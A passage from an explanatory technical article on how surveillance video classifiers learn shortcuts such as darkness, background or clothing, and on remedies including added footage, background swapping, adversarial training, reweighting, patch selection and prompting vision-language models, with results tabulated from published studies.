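Alwis and colleagues tested the method on videos of gallbladder surgery after deliberately changing some of the labels. A wrongly labelled frame had a higher average error than a correctly labelled one in 92.0% of pairs, compared with 81.8% when they used only the final copy. When they instead swapped the order of two stages of the operation, the method scored 78.5% and the final copy alone scored 44.6%. On five cooking tasks, the method scored only 57.3% to 70.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

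The method also tolerated some mistakes in its own training labels. With 20% of the training videos corrupted, the 92.0% fell only to 90.4%. But the researchers had introduced those mistakes deliberately. If annotators consistently label quiet night scenes "fighting", a network can learn the mistake and predict the same wrong label.

The danger is greater still when the labels are right and the footage is skewed. These are the errors of the classifier that combined night and motion, for clips in which the motion cue points the right way:

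| Clip | Error if the label is right | Error if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Night fight | 0.02 | 3.95 |
| Quiet night scene | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Daytime fight | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Quiet daytime scene | 0.02 | 3.95 |

To a classifier that has learned the rule "night means fight", a correctly labelled daytime fight looks more like a labelling mistake than one that an annotator has wrongly labelled "normal". Suppose an engineer deletes the 100 clips with the largest errors from the original 1,000. Those are the 50 daytime fights and the 50 quiet night scenes, so the rule would then fit every remaining clip.

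Averaging over saved copies could make this worse, because networks often rely most on a shortcut early in training. A copy that has learned only the night rule has an error of 2.30 on a correctly labelled daytime fight and 0.11 on a mislabelled one.

Alwis and colleagues warn that unusual events can also produce large errors, and they treat the list as a guide for human review. For surveillance footage, engineers should also check a random sample of night clips, since mislabelled quiet scenes may never reach the top of the list. If a clip near the top is correctly labelled, it is probably worth collecting more like it.

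### Ordinary footage from the places of incidents

An obvious remedy for the night rule is to add quiet night scenes. The original training set had 450 fights and 50 normal clips at night, and 50 fights and 450 normal clips by day. The table shows the best possible scores after engineers add clips, if the motion cue stays right 85% of the time:

| Training set | Night, fight-like motion | Night, calm motion | Day, fight-like motion | Day, calm motion |
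|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Plus 400 quiet night scenes | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Plus 400 quiet night scenes and 400 daytime fights | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The quiet night scenes stop the false alarms on calm nights, but the daytime fight still scores 0.39. The engineers need more clips of daytime fights to catch it. They could instead balance the set by deleting clips until each of the four groups has 50, but that discards 80% of the data.

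The same applies to places. Adding ordinary footage from a petrol station where a robbery took place should reduce false alarms there, but it doesn't train the classifier to recognise robberies in places where the training data shows none.

Adding varied footage without labels can also help. Jain and colleagues added 11,000 unlabelled videos of human actions to the UCF-Crime training set and let their models label them. Average precision on XD-Violence, which the models hadn't trained on, rose from 58.1% to 65.1%. The AUC on UCF-Crime barely changed (84.5% to 84.6%), so testing only on that dataset would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

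To limit bad labels, one method gave more weight to segments that two networks, built on different pretrained models, represented similarly. But both networks learned from UCF-Crime, so, like a panel of annotators, they may agree because they share a shortcut.

### Look-alikes and staged incidents

Look-alikes are ordinary acts that resemble the target behaviour. For *A dataset for automatic violence detection in videos*, Bianculli, Falcionelli and colleagues (2020) filmed actors hugging, clapping and giving high fives as look-alikes, and punching, kicking and stabbing as violence. Two cameras recorded all 230 violent and 120 non-violent clips in the same room, so a network can't use the room to predict the label and has to use something about the people.

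A network trained on these clips may still learn a shortcut. The violent clips include beatings with a cane and attacks with a toy knife or gun, but none of the listed non-violent actions involves such objects. A network could learn that a cane means violence and later flag someone who walks with one. A better set would include non-violent clips of people leaning on canes. Bianculli and colleagues didn't measure whether training on their clips reduces false alarms.

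Engineers can find useful examples of harmless behaviour that looks like violence among a system's mistakes. *Efficient Human Violence Recognition for Surveillance in Real Time* reports a test on 87 ordinary street videos from Peru, filmed by day and by night. The only false alarm came from a conversation in which one person fell and the other tried to hold them up. (One error in 87 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.) *Improving Video Violence Recognition with Human Interaction Learning on 3D Skeleton Point Clouds* (2023) also describes harmless physical contact that a network mistook for violence.

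Adding look-alike clips can teach a theft classifier a spurious rule. If the training set pairs a clip of a thief taking a shirt with one of an employee taking a shirt in the same way, and the labels are "theft" and "normal", the network may learn that people without uniforms steal. If both clips have the label "removes item from shelf", that rule no longer helps the network label the pair correctly.

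If all the thefts in the training footage are acted and all the ordinary shopping is real, a classifier can learn to distinguish staged footage from real footage instead of recognising theft. Yao and colleagues removed one clue by staging thefts in the same shop where they recorded ordinary customers, with other shoppers present. Actors may still move differently from real thieves, so they should also perform ordinary shopping. Engineers should also train on some real thefts and test on others, because models that did well on acted thefts did much worse on real ones.

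### Swapping backgrounds in training

Engineers can also break a link between behaviour and place by editing the footage they have. Zhou and colleagues cut the people out of videos of 50 everyday actions and pasted them onto unrelated backgrounds from Places365, a collection of photographs of places. They kept the originals too, which doubled the training set from 24,668 videos to 49,336. These are the results for Slow-Only, their basic classifier:

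| Measure | Original videos only | With swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary videos | 49.94% | 46.56% |
| Names the person's action in swapped videos | 9.62% | 14.73% |
| Names the background's action in swapped videos | 23.42% | 14.41% |
| Accuracy on mimed actions | 6.87% | 10.24% |

Answers that followed the background fell by more than a third, but accuracy on ordinary test videos also fell by 3.4 points. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the background helps a model classify ordinary videos correctly. The drop in answers that followed the background may partly reflect the classifier's exposure to pasted figures in training, since the swapped test videos contain them too. That can't explain the gain on mimed actions, because those videos were unedited, but accuracy on them is still very low.

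The loss of accuracy on ordinary videos varied a lot with the network's design. In one network that received both the whole picture and a cut-out of the person, accuracy on these videos fell from 52.16% to 39.72%, while background answers fell from 20.36% to 7.65%. Another network lost more than half its accuracy on ordinary videos.

For surveillance footage, engineers would have to change the backgrounds in both fight clips and normal clips. If they pasted only the fighters onto new streets, the ragged outlines left by the editing would predict the label "fighting". They would also have to keep any setting that is part of a behaviour's definition, such as a boxing ring.

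### Generated incidents

Video generators could supply the missing daytime fights. In *GV-VAD*, Cai, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write paired descriptions, such as a passenger collapsing at a station and commuters waiting calmly at one. They generated 300 abnormal and 300 normal videos. Because both classes include generated videos, an artificial look doesn't reveal the label.

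Adding the generated videos to all the real UCF-Crime footage raised the AUC from 88.7% to 89.3%, after the researchers had filtered the videos and halved their weight in training. Differences that small between models on this test set are usually unreliable. With a quarter of the real footage, the AUC rose from 86.6% to 87.5%. Neither increase shows whether the model relied less on shortcuts, because pooled AUC can hide that reliance.

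Generated footage is a poor replacement for real footage. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Pistachio*, generated 4,962 videos covering 31 kinds of incident. They trained a model called CLIP-TSA on different mixtures and tested it on real UCF-Crime videos:

| Training footage | AUC on UCF-Crime |
|---|---|
| Generated only | 61.58% |
| All the real training footage | 82.56% |
| Generated plus 10% of the real footage | 83.96% |
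| Generated plus 50% of the real footage | 86.79% |

Much of the recovery in the third row may come from the real videos. The comparison lacks a score for a model trained on 10% of the real footage alone, and in the experiment by Cai and colleagues, a model trained on a quarter of the real footage came within about two points of one trained on all of it.

Generators also do poorly on the behaviour that is hardest to label. *PA-VAD* (2025) reports that its generated explosions and brief collisions were convincing, but that its shoplifting clips often showed largely normal behaviour. The label "shoplifting" is wrong for such a clip, and a network can fit it only by treating ordinary shopping, or the shop, as a sign of theft, so someone has to watch the generated clips before training.

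### Cost, rarity and privacy

Gao and colleagues report that their original labelling took about 650 hours and 20 annotators. If that is the total working time, the annotators spent roughly five minutes per video on timings, descriptions and questions together. Li and colleagues needed only about two person-days to check their generated videos by hand, but producing the dataset's 29 hours of footage took about 20 days on 32 high-end graphics processors.

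Adding ordinary footage is the easiest remedy, because the cameras already record it. Real incidents are scarce, so missed events are harder to correct than false alarms. Yao and colleagues obtained recordings of only 53 real thefts, and they cite an estimate that American shops catch shoplifters in about 2% of cases. Recorded thefts are therefore mostly the ones somebody noticed, and if staff watch teenagers in hoods more closely, those teenagers will be overrepresented in the recordings.

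Collecting real footage of shootings and stabbings also raises ethical problems. In *GTA-Crime*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) staged such attacks in the video game Grand Theft Auto 5. They trained their system to make the features of game and real footage more alike, and report that this consistently improved detection of real attacks.

Bianculli and colleagues had written consent from their actors, but researchers can't expect to get it from thieves or passers-by. The dataset by Yao and colleagues protects people's privacy by showing them as moving skeletons, but outside researchers who doubt a label can't check it against the shirt, the bag or the till.

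## Changing the model's input and training

Footage of 400 daytime fights could take years to collect. In the meantime, engineers can use the footage they have and either remove the shortcut from the network's input or change the training so that relying on the shortcut no longer reduces the error.

### Cutting out the person

Zhou and colleagues used software to remove everything except the person from each video, then trained the Slow-Only network on what was left so that it couldn't use the background. They also built three networks that receive both the whole video and the cut-out of the person. One adds the features from the two sources together, one places them side by side, and one learns how much weight to give the person and the background.

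The table covers 50 everyday actions. The two middle columns come from the action-swap test, in which the person and the background suggest different actions.

| Input | Accuracy on ordinary videos | Names the person's action | Names the background's action | Accuracy on mimed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 49.93% | 9.62% | 23.42% | 6.87% |
| Person only | 23.46% | 23.34% | 2.09% | 9.54% |
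| Both, features added | 52.15% | 12.76% | 20.36% | 7.85% |
| Both, side by side | 51.51% | 12.80% | 19.80% | 8.28% |
| Both, learned weighting | 52.03% | 12.80% | 19.64% | 7.85% |

The person-only network chose the action that matched the background about as often as random guessing among 50 actions would. It was equally accurate on ordinary videos and those with swapped backgrounds, so the background no longer mattered. But its accuracy was below 25%, far too low for an alarm system.

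The networks that received both inputs were slightly more accurate than the original on ordinary videos, perhaps partly because they are larger. They still named the action associated with the background much more often than the action the person was performing. The cut-out gives them a clearer view of the person, but nothing in their training discourages them from using the background.

Removing the background around a person does little against the night rule, because a person filmed on a dark street still looks dark. It also leaves a hood visible, and software that keeps only the person's pixels deletes a knife in their hand.

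### Skeletons and motion maps

Reducing people to moving skeletons also removes lighting and clothing. Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues (2025), in *Shopformer*, describe such a system, which learns only from ordinary shopping. One network learns to compress sequences of body points, and a second learns to reconstruct the compressed sequences. The second should reconstruct familiar movements well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the system detects theft from the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction.

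Rashvand and colleagues argue that skeletons reduce bias because they leave out irrelevant details of the scene, but some shortcuts remain. Each body point is a pair of coordinates in the picture, so a network can learn from where people stand and how tall they are unless engineers remove that information. A child or someone with a limp may move in ways that were rare in the training footage, and could trigger a false alarm for that reason alone. Skeletons would also preserve the backward step that accompanied kicking in NTU RGB+D, because it is a movement.

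Skeletons also depend on software that can find people's joints. Benschop, van Gemert and colleagues found in *Motion representations for privacy-aware cross-domain action recognition* (2026) that the software's output was unusable on almost all UCF-Crime videos. If the software loses joints mainly in dark footage, missing joints become a new sign of darkness.

Benschop and colleagues used two kinds of motion map instead. Optical flow records how far and in which direction each point in the picture moves between two frames. A motion history image records how recently each pixel changed, by the rule

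$$H_t = \begin{cases} 25 & \text{if the pixel has just changed} \\ \max(0,\, H_{t-1} - 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a fist passed through a pixel ten frames ago and nothing has moved there since, the pixel's value is 15. The pixels showing a car that has been parked for a while are all zero.

A network trained on motion maps of Kinetics videos recognised 31% of clips in a new set of 51 actions and 52% in another set of 101, without further training. It did better than some networks that used ordinary video. Other software predicted people's skin colour from optical flow little better than chance. Motion history images reveal more than optical flow because they still show the outline of the body. Darkness might also be detectable in both kinds of map, since grainy night footage flickers even when nothing moves.

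### Giving the background its own network

The surroundings can also help a classifier in places it has never seen. For *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025) collected 5,070 pairs of 15-second videos from 389 cameras in African national parks. One video in each pair shows a wild chimpanzee, and the other shows the same place without one. The researchers tested networks on footage from cameras not used in training and averaged the precision over 14 behaviours.

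A standard video network scored 30.9%. A second network, trained only on the empty videos with their partners' labels, scored 21.4%, while guessing based on how common each behaviour was scored 14.9%. The researchers then left both networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on their combined features, which raised the score to 39.2%.

The link between place and behaviour is probably unusually dependable here, because in any park chimpanzees climb where there are trees and feed at termite mounds. By contrast, a link between petrol stations and robbery may exist only because of which videos people uploaded. The benefit also depended on the network. A newer design improved from 35.3% to 38.1% on this measure but got worse on another, which pools all the behaviours.

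Brookes and colleagues also tried subtracting the empty scene's features during training:

$$z = z_{\text{animal}} - (1 - \alpha)\, z_{\text{empty}}$$

α rose from 0 to 1 during training, so the subtraction was complete at the start and absent by the end. The finished network therefore doesn't need an empty video. The method raised the standard network's score from 30.9% to 36.3%, and the newer network's from 35.3% to 39.0%. Street cameras record plenty of empty scenes, so a supplier could try the same thing cheaply. An empty scene recorded at the same hour would match the footage in darkness as well as location.

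### Training against a scene detector

Adversarial training leaves the input alone and penalises the network for keeping information about the shortcut. An early version for video comes from Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*. They added a second, smaller network that tries to name the scene from the first network's features. The first network trains to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{action}} - \lambda L_{\text{scene}}$$

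where the two terms are the errors in naming the action and the scene, and λ was 0.5. The second network trains to get the scene right, while the first trains to name the action and make the scene hard to recognise. Their videos had no scene labels, so Choi and colleagues used the guesses of an existing scene classifier. They also blanked out the people in some videos and trained the first network to be as unsure as possible about the action.

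The second network's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%. Random guessing would give 0.3%. After further training on HMDB51, a set of 6,766 clips of 51 actions, the first network's accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 53.6% without the two additions.

This method requires engineers to name the shortcut in advance. It can also make the network worse at recognising the behaviour. In the night example, 90% of the fights happen at night and 90% of the normal clips by day. If a network recognised every fight perfectly, its features would let a lighting detector guess correctly 90% of the time. Penalising the network for that would push it to recognise fights less well. Engineers can avoid this by training one lighting detector on the fights and another on the normal clips, because each can then succeed only by detecting the lighting itself.

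### Training against a frozen frame

Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, penalise a network for recognising an action without movement, so nobody has to name the scene, the clothing or the lighting. They take the middle frame of each clip and repeat it to make a frozen clip. The network receives both versions and trains to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{moving}} - w_1 L_{\text{frozen}} - w_2 H_{\text{frozen}} + w_3 G_{\text{frozen}}$$

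The first two terms are the errors on the moving and frozen clips, and the *w*s are fixed weights. *H* is the entropy of the network's output for the frozen clip, which is highest when the network gives every action the same probability. *G* measures how sharply that output changes when the frozen picture changes slightly, and penalising it makes training more stable.

The entropy term stops the network from recognising the action in the frozen picture and then giving a different answer, which it learned to do with only the first two terms. A fight classifier, for example, could confidently label every frozen dark street "normal" while still using darkness to recognise fights in moving clips.

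StillMix, from the team that devised the SCUBA and SCUFO tests, also targets cues visible in a still picture. It uses a network that receives only single frames to find frames that make the label easy to guess. It then mixes these frames into other training videos but keeps those videos' original labels. In the night example, a dark street might appear faintly over a quiet daytime scene labelled "normal", which would make darkness a less reliable guide to the label.

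Fioresi and colleagues compared the methods on HMDB51:

| Training | Ordinary clips | New background, person moving (SCUBA) | New background, person frozen (SCUFO) | Right when moving and wrong when frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.92% | 43.93% | 20.46% | 27.84% |
| Scene detector (Choi and colleagues) | 74.66% | 40.02% | 20.22% | 22.88% |
| StillMix | 74.82% | 51.81% | 13.39% | 40.28% |
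| ALBAR | 72.81% | 53.53% | 1.50% | 53.22% |
| ALBAR and StillMix | 74.31% | 54.24% | 1.35% | 53.68% |

The last two columns favour ALBAR because it trains the network to fail on frozen clips, and SCUFO consists of frozen clips. The SCUBA column is a fairer comparison, where ALBAR leads StillMix by less than two points. The scene detector did worse than standard training on new backgrounds, so it may not reduce reliance on the scene much in practice.

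Fioresi and colleagues also gave features from their HMDB51 network to the surveillance model MGFN. With these features, MGFN's pooled AUC on UCF-Crime was 84.91%, compared with 82.39% for features from a network trained the standard way. Both are below the 86.67% that MGFN reaches with its usual features, and pooled AUC doesn't measure how much the model relied on the scene.

They acknowledge that their method assumes static information is never useful. That is a serious drawback for surveillance, where someone may point a gun without moving or lie unconscious on the pavement. The method also does not remove shortcuts that involve movement, such as passing headlights or the backward step.

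### Features that work for easy and difficult segments

One problem with multiple-instance learning is that the model trains mostly on segments it already scores with confidence. Lv and colleagues bring the other segments back into training. They cut each video into one-second segments and keep the model's last five scores for each. The 30% of segments whose scores vary least form a confident set, and the rest form an ambiguous set. They then divide the ambiguous set into two clusters of similar segments.

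The model has to learn one scoring rule that separates incidents from normal footage in the confident set and also separates the two clusters in the ambiguous set. Smoke might accompany explosions in the confident set but not in the ambiguous one, so a feature that works in both sets is more likely to reflect the incident itself. This method doesn't require anyone to suspect smoke beforehand.

Pooled AUC on UCF-Crime rose from 80.67% to 86.75%. Part of the rise came from self-training, in which the model labels ambiguous segments itself; this step alone raised the AUC to 82.01%. When Lv and colleagues put 90% of the segments in the confident set, the full method reached only 83.1%, which suggests that the ambiguous segments contribute. Most of the improvement was on incidents with little movement, such as vandalism.

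Clustering is the weak point because nothing guarantees that the two clusters correspond to incidents and normal footage. If the ambiguous segments differ most in lighting, the clusters could be day and night, and the model would learn to separate those. Lv and colleagues hope to find something better than clustering. Their evidence that the model relies less on smoke consists of example videos, so it is much weaker than their evidence of a higher AUC.

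### Giving each group equal weight

Engineers who know the shortcut can correct for it by changing how much each clip counts. To make each of the four groups in the night example count as much as 250 clips, they would give each clip a weight of 0.56 in a group of 450 and a weight of 5 in a group of 50. The table gives the lowest average error the classifier can reach in each group, before and after reweighting.

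| Group | Clips | Weight per clip | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night fights | 450 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Quiet night scenes | 50 | 5 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Daytime fights | 50 | 5 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Quiet daytime scenes | 450 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

With these weights, "night means fight" is right exactly half the time, so its log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5), or zero. Only the motion cue then affects the score, which is 0.85 for a clip with fight-like motion and 0.15 for a calm one, by day or night. Adding 800 clips would give the same scores, but reweighting requires no new footage.

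On the new camera, the reweighted classifier would do as well as the motion-only one, with 1,499 false alarms instead of 4,995. On test footage with the old coincidence, its accuracy would drop from 90% to 85%.

At each step, worst-group training gives more weight to the group with the highest average error. In this example the result is the same, with all four groups at 0.42. The two methods differ when one group is harder to classify. If fights are difficult to see in the dark, worst-group training gives night fights extra weight, which may increase the error on the other groups.

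Weighting doesn't add the missing variety. The 50 daytime fights now count for a quarter of the training, and a large network could memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. By a standard formula, the weighted set carries about as much information as 360 equally weighted clips. A mislabelled clip in a small group also does nine times as much harm as one in a large group. Weighting can't help if the training set has no daytime fights.

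Engineers also have to know which group each clip belongs to. Software can measure brightness, but somebody would have to record who is wearing a hood. If nobody knows the shortcut, engineers can give extra weight to the clips that a first classifier gets wrong. Many of those clips will be exceptions to the shortcut, but others will be mislabelled.

### Making the model choose part of the picture

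Another approach makes the model find where in the picture the incident happens, still using only video-level labels. *Localizing to Debias* (Abdulaziz, Al-Abri and colleagues, 2026) applies this to surveillance footage. The scorer UR-DMU first selects suspicious segments. A second network then divides each segment into small patches, discards patches in several rounds and scores what remains.

The second network could keep a striking piece of background, so training rewards it for keeping patches that contain movement. It measures movement by comparing a patch's features *x* when the patch plays forwards and backwards:

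$$m = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert x - x_{\text{reversed}} \rVert$$

A blank wall gives the same features in both directions, so *m* is zero.

Abdulaziz and colleagues measured reliance on the scene by averaging how far the bias-AUC was from 0.5 across a range of scene factors. An average of zero would mean that the model scored all kinds of quiet footage alike.

| Model | VideoMAEv2 features | I3D features |
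|---|---|---|
| UR-DMU | 0.113 | 0.093 |
| UR-DMU with patch selection | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| PiVAD, an existing model without patch selection | 0.084 | 0.064 |

Patch selection reduced the distance by 0.013 with both sets of features. It didn't reduce accuracy with VideoMAEv2, where the pooled AUC on UCF-Crime rose from 88.07% to 88.51%. But PiVAD did better on both sets, and switching from VideoMAEv2 to I3D features helped more than selecting patches did. The researchers also used a single random seed, so an improvement this small could be partly due to chance. They call their system a transparent baseline and don't claim to have solved the problem.

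The effect may be small partly because the first scorer still receives features of the whole picture, and partly because some shortcuts appear in every patch. For example, every patch of an infrared picture is grey, so choosing patches can't remove that cue.

In a further experiment, the network reduced the influence of unwanted patches instead of discarding them. Average precision for finding the right frames rose from 37.1% to 42.8%, but for finding the right patches it fell from 25.8% to 18.7%. A developer who checked only the frame scores would have missed that the model had become worse at locating where in the frame something happened.

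### General models and written instructions

A general vision-language model can judge footage without training on labelled fights or thefts. It can't learn the night rule from a supplier's annotators, but it has learned shortcuts from its own training data. In the action-swap test, for example, even the larger InternVL3 chose the action that matched the background more often than the one the person was performing.

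Instructions can reduce a model's reliance on the background. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, videos with swapped backgrounds and five possible answers. Telling it to consider only the person and ignore the background reduced the share of answers that matched the background by 4.75 percentage points. They then had another model write 20 prompts one after another, using each prompt's scores to improve the next. The best prompt reduced the share by 9.85 points. Picking the best of 20 probably overstates the benefit a little, but a new prompt costs almost nothing and doesn't require access to the model's weights. An operator would have to word the prompt carefully, because a model that ignores the background can't distinguish a boxing match from an assault.

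*Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) describes a shop system built around such a model. Cheaper software follows each customer and passes on those who stay for at least three seconds and trigger one of three signals: standing near an object, seeming to pick one up, or having a hand close to the body. The language model then receives five cropped pictures of the person in order. The prompt lists visible acts, such as putting an item into a pocket, and asks for a verdict of "confirmed", "uncertain" or "normal" rather than asking whether the person is stealing.

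Yagersew tested the language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, on 86 staged thefts and 83 normal clips from a controlled setting. With "uncertain" counted as an alarm, the model flagged 51 of the thefts and 6 of the normal clips, a recall of 59.3% and a precision of 89.5%.

The precision is that high because half the clips were thefts. If the model checked 10,000 customers, of whom 100 were stealing, the same error rates would mean catching 59 thieves and wrongly flagging about 716 other people, so only one alarm in 13 would be right. With just 83 normal clips, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 15%.

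Yagersew attributes the missed thefts to the gaps between the five pictures and expects better results in a shop, where the cheaper software would choose the moment. The test didn't include that software, so the improvement is still a guess. The software could also miss some thefts.

Cropping removes most of the shop from the picture but leaves the customer's clothes, so the model could still treat a hood as suspicious. The hand signal depends on skeletons, and Yagersew warns that their accuracy may vary with body type and clothing. The signal is also very loose, because it counts a wrist as close if its distance from the middle of the torso is at most 30% of the person's height, and most people standing with their arms at their sides meet that condition.

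### What each remedy requires and costs

| Remedy | What engineers must know about the shortcut | Effect on ordinary accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-only video | It is in the background | 49.9% to 23.5% | Everyday actions |
| Whole video plus cut-out | It is in the background | Up about 2 points | Everyday actions |
| Scene detector | Which cue it is | Up 0.7 points on HMDB51 | Everyday actions |
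| StillMix | It is visible in a still frame | Up 0.9 points on HMDB51 | Everyday actions |
| ALBAR | It is visible in a still frame | Down 1.1 points on HMDB51 | Everyday actions, plus pooled AUC on UCF-Crime |
| Confident and ambiguous sets | Nothing | AUC up 6.1 points, partly from self-training | Surveillance footage, but no measured shortcut test |
| Equal group weights | Which cue it is, and which clips have it | 90% to 85% | The invented night example |
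| Patch selection | Nothing | AUC up 0.4 points with VideoMAEv2 | Surveillance footage, tested with bias-AUC |
| Prompts | It is in the background | Not measured on ordinary videos | Everyday actions |

Patch selection is the only remedy in the table whose effect on shortcuts was measured on surveillance footage, and that effect was small. The larger improvements were measured on short clips of everyday actions, where the person usually fills much more of the picture than on a street camera.

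For a known shortcut such as darkness, equal weights are a sensible first step if the training set has enough exceptions. For an unknown one, StillMix is worth trying because it didn't reduce ordinary accuracy on HMDB51. The tests are still needed after either method, because removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Fioresi and colleagues also tested FAME, a method that mixes the people and backgrounds of different videos in training. It raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 43.93% to 51.40%, but it also raised accuracy on frozen clips from 20.46% to 26.92%. The network relied less on the background and more on the person's appearance.
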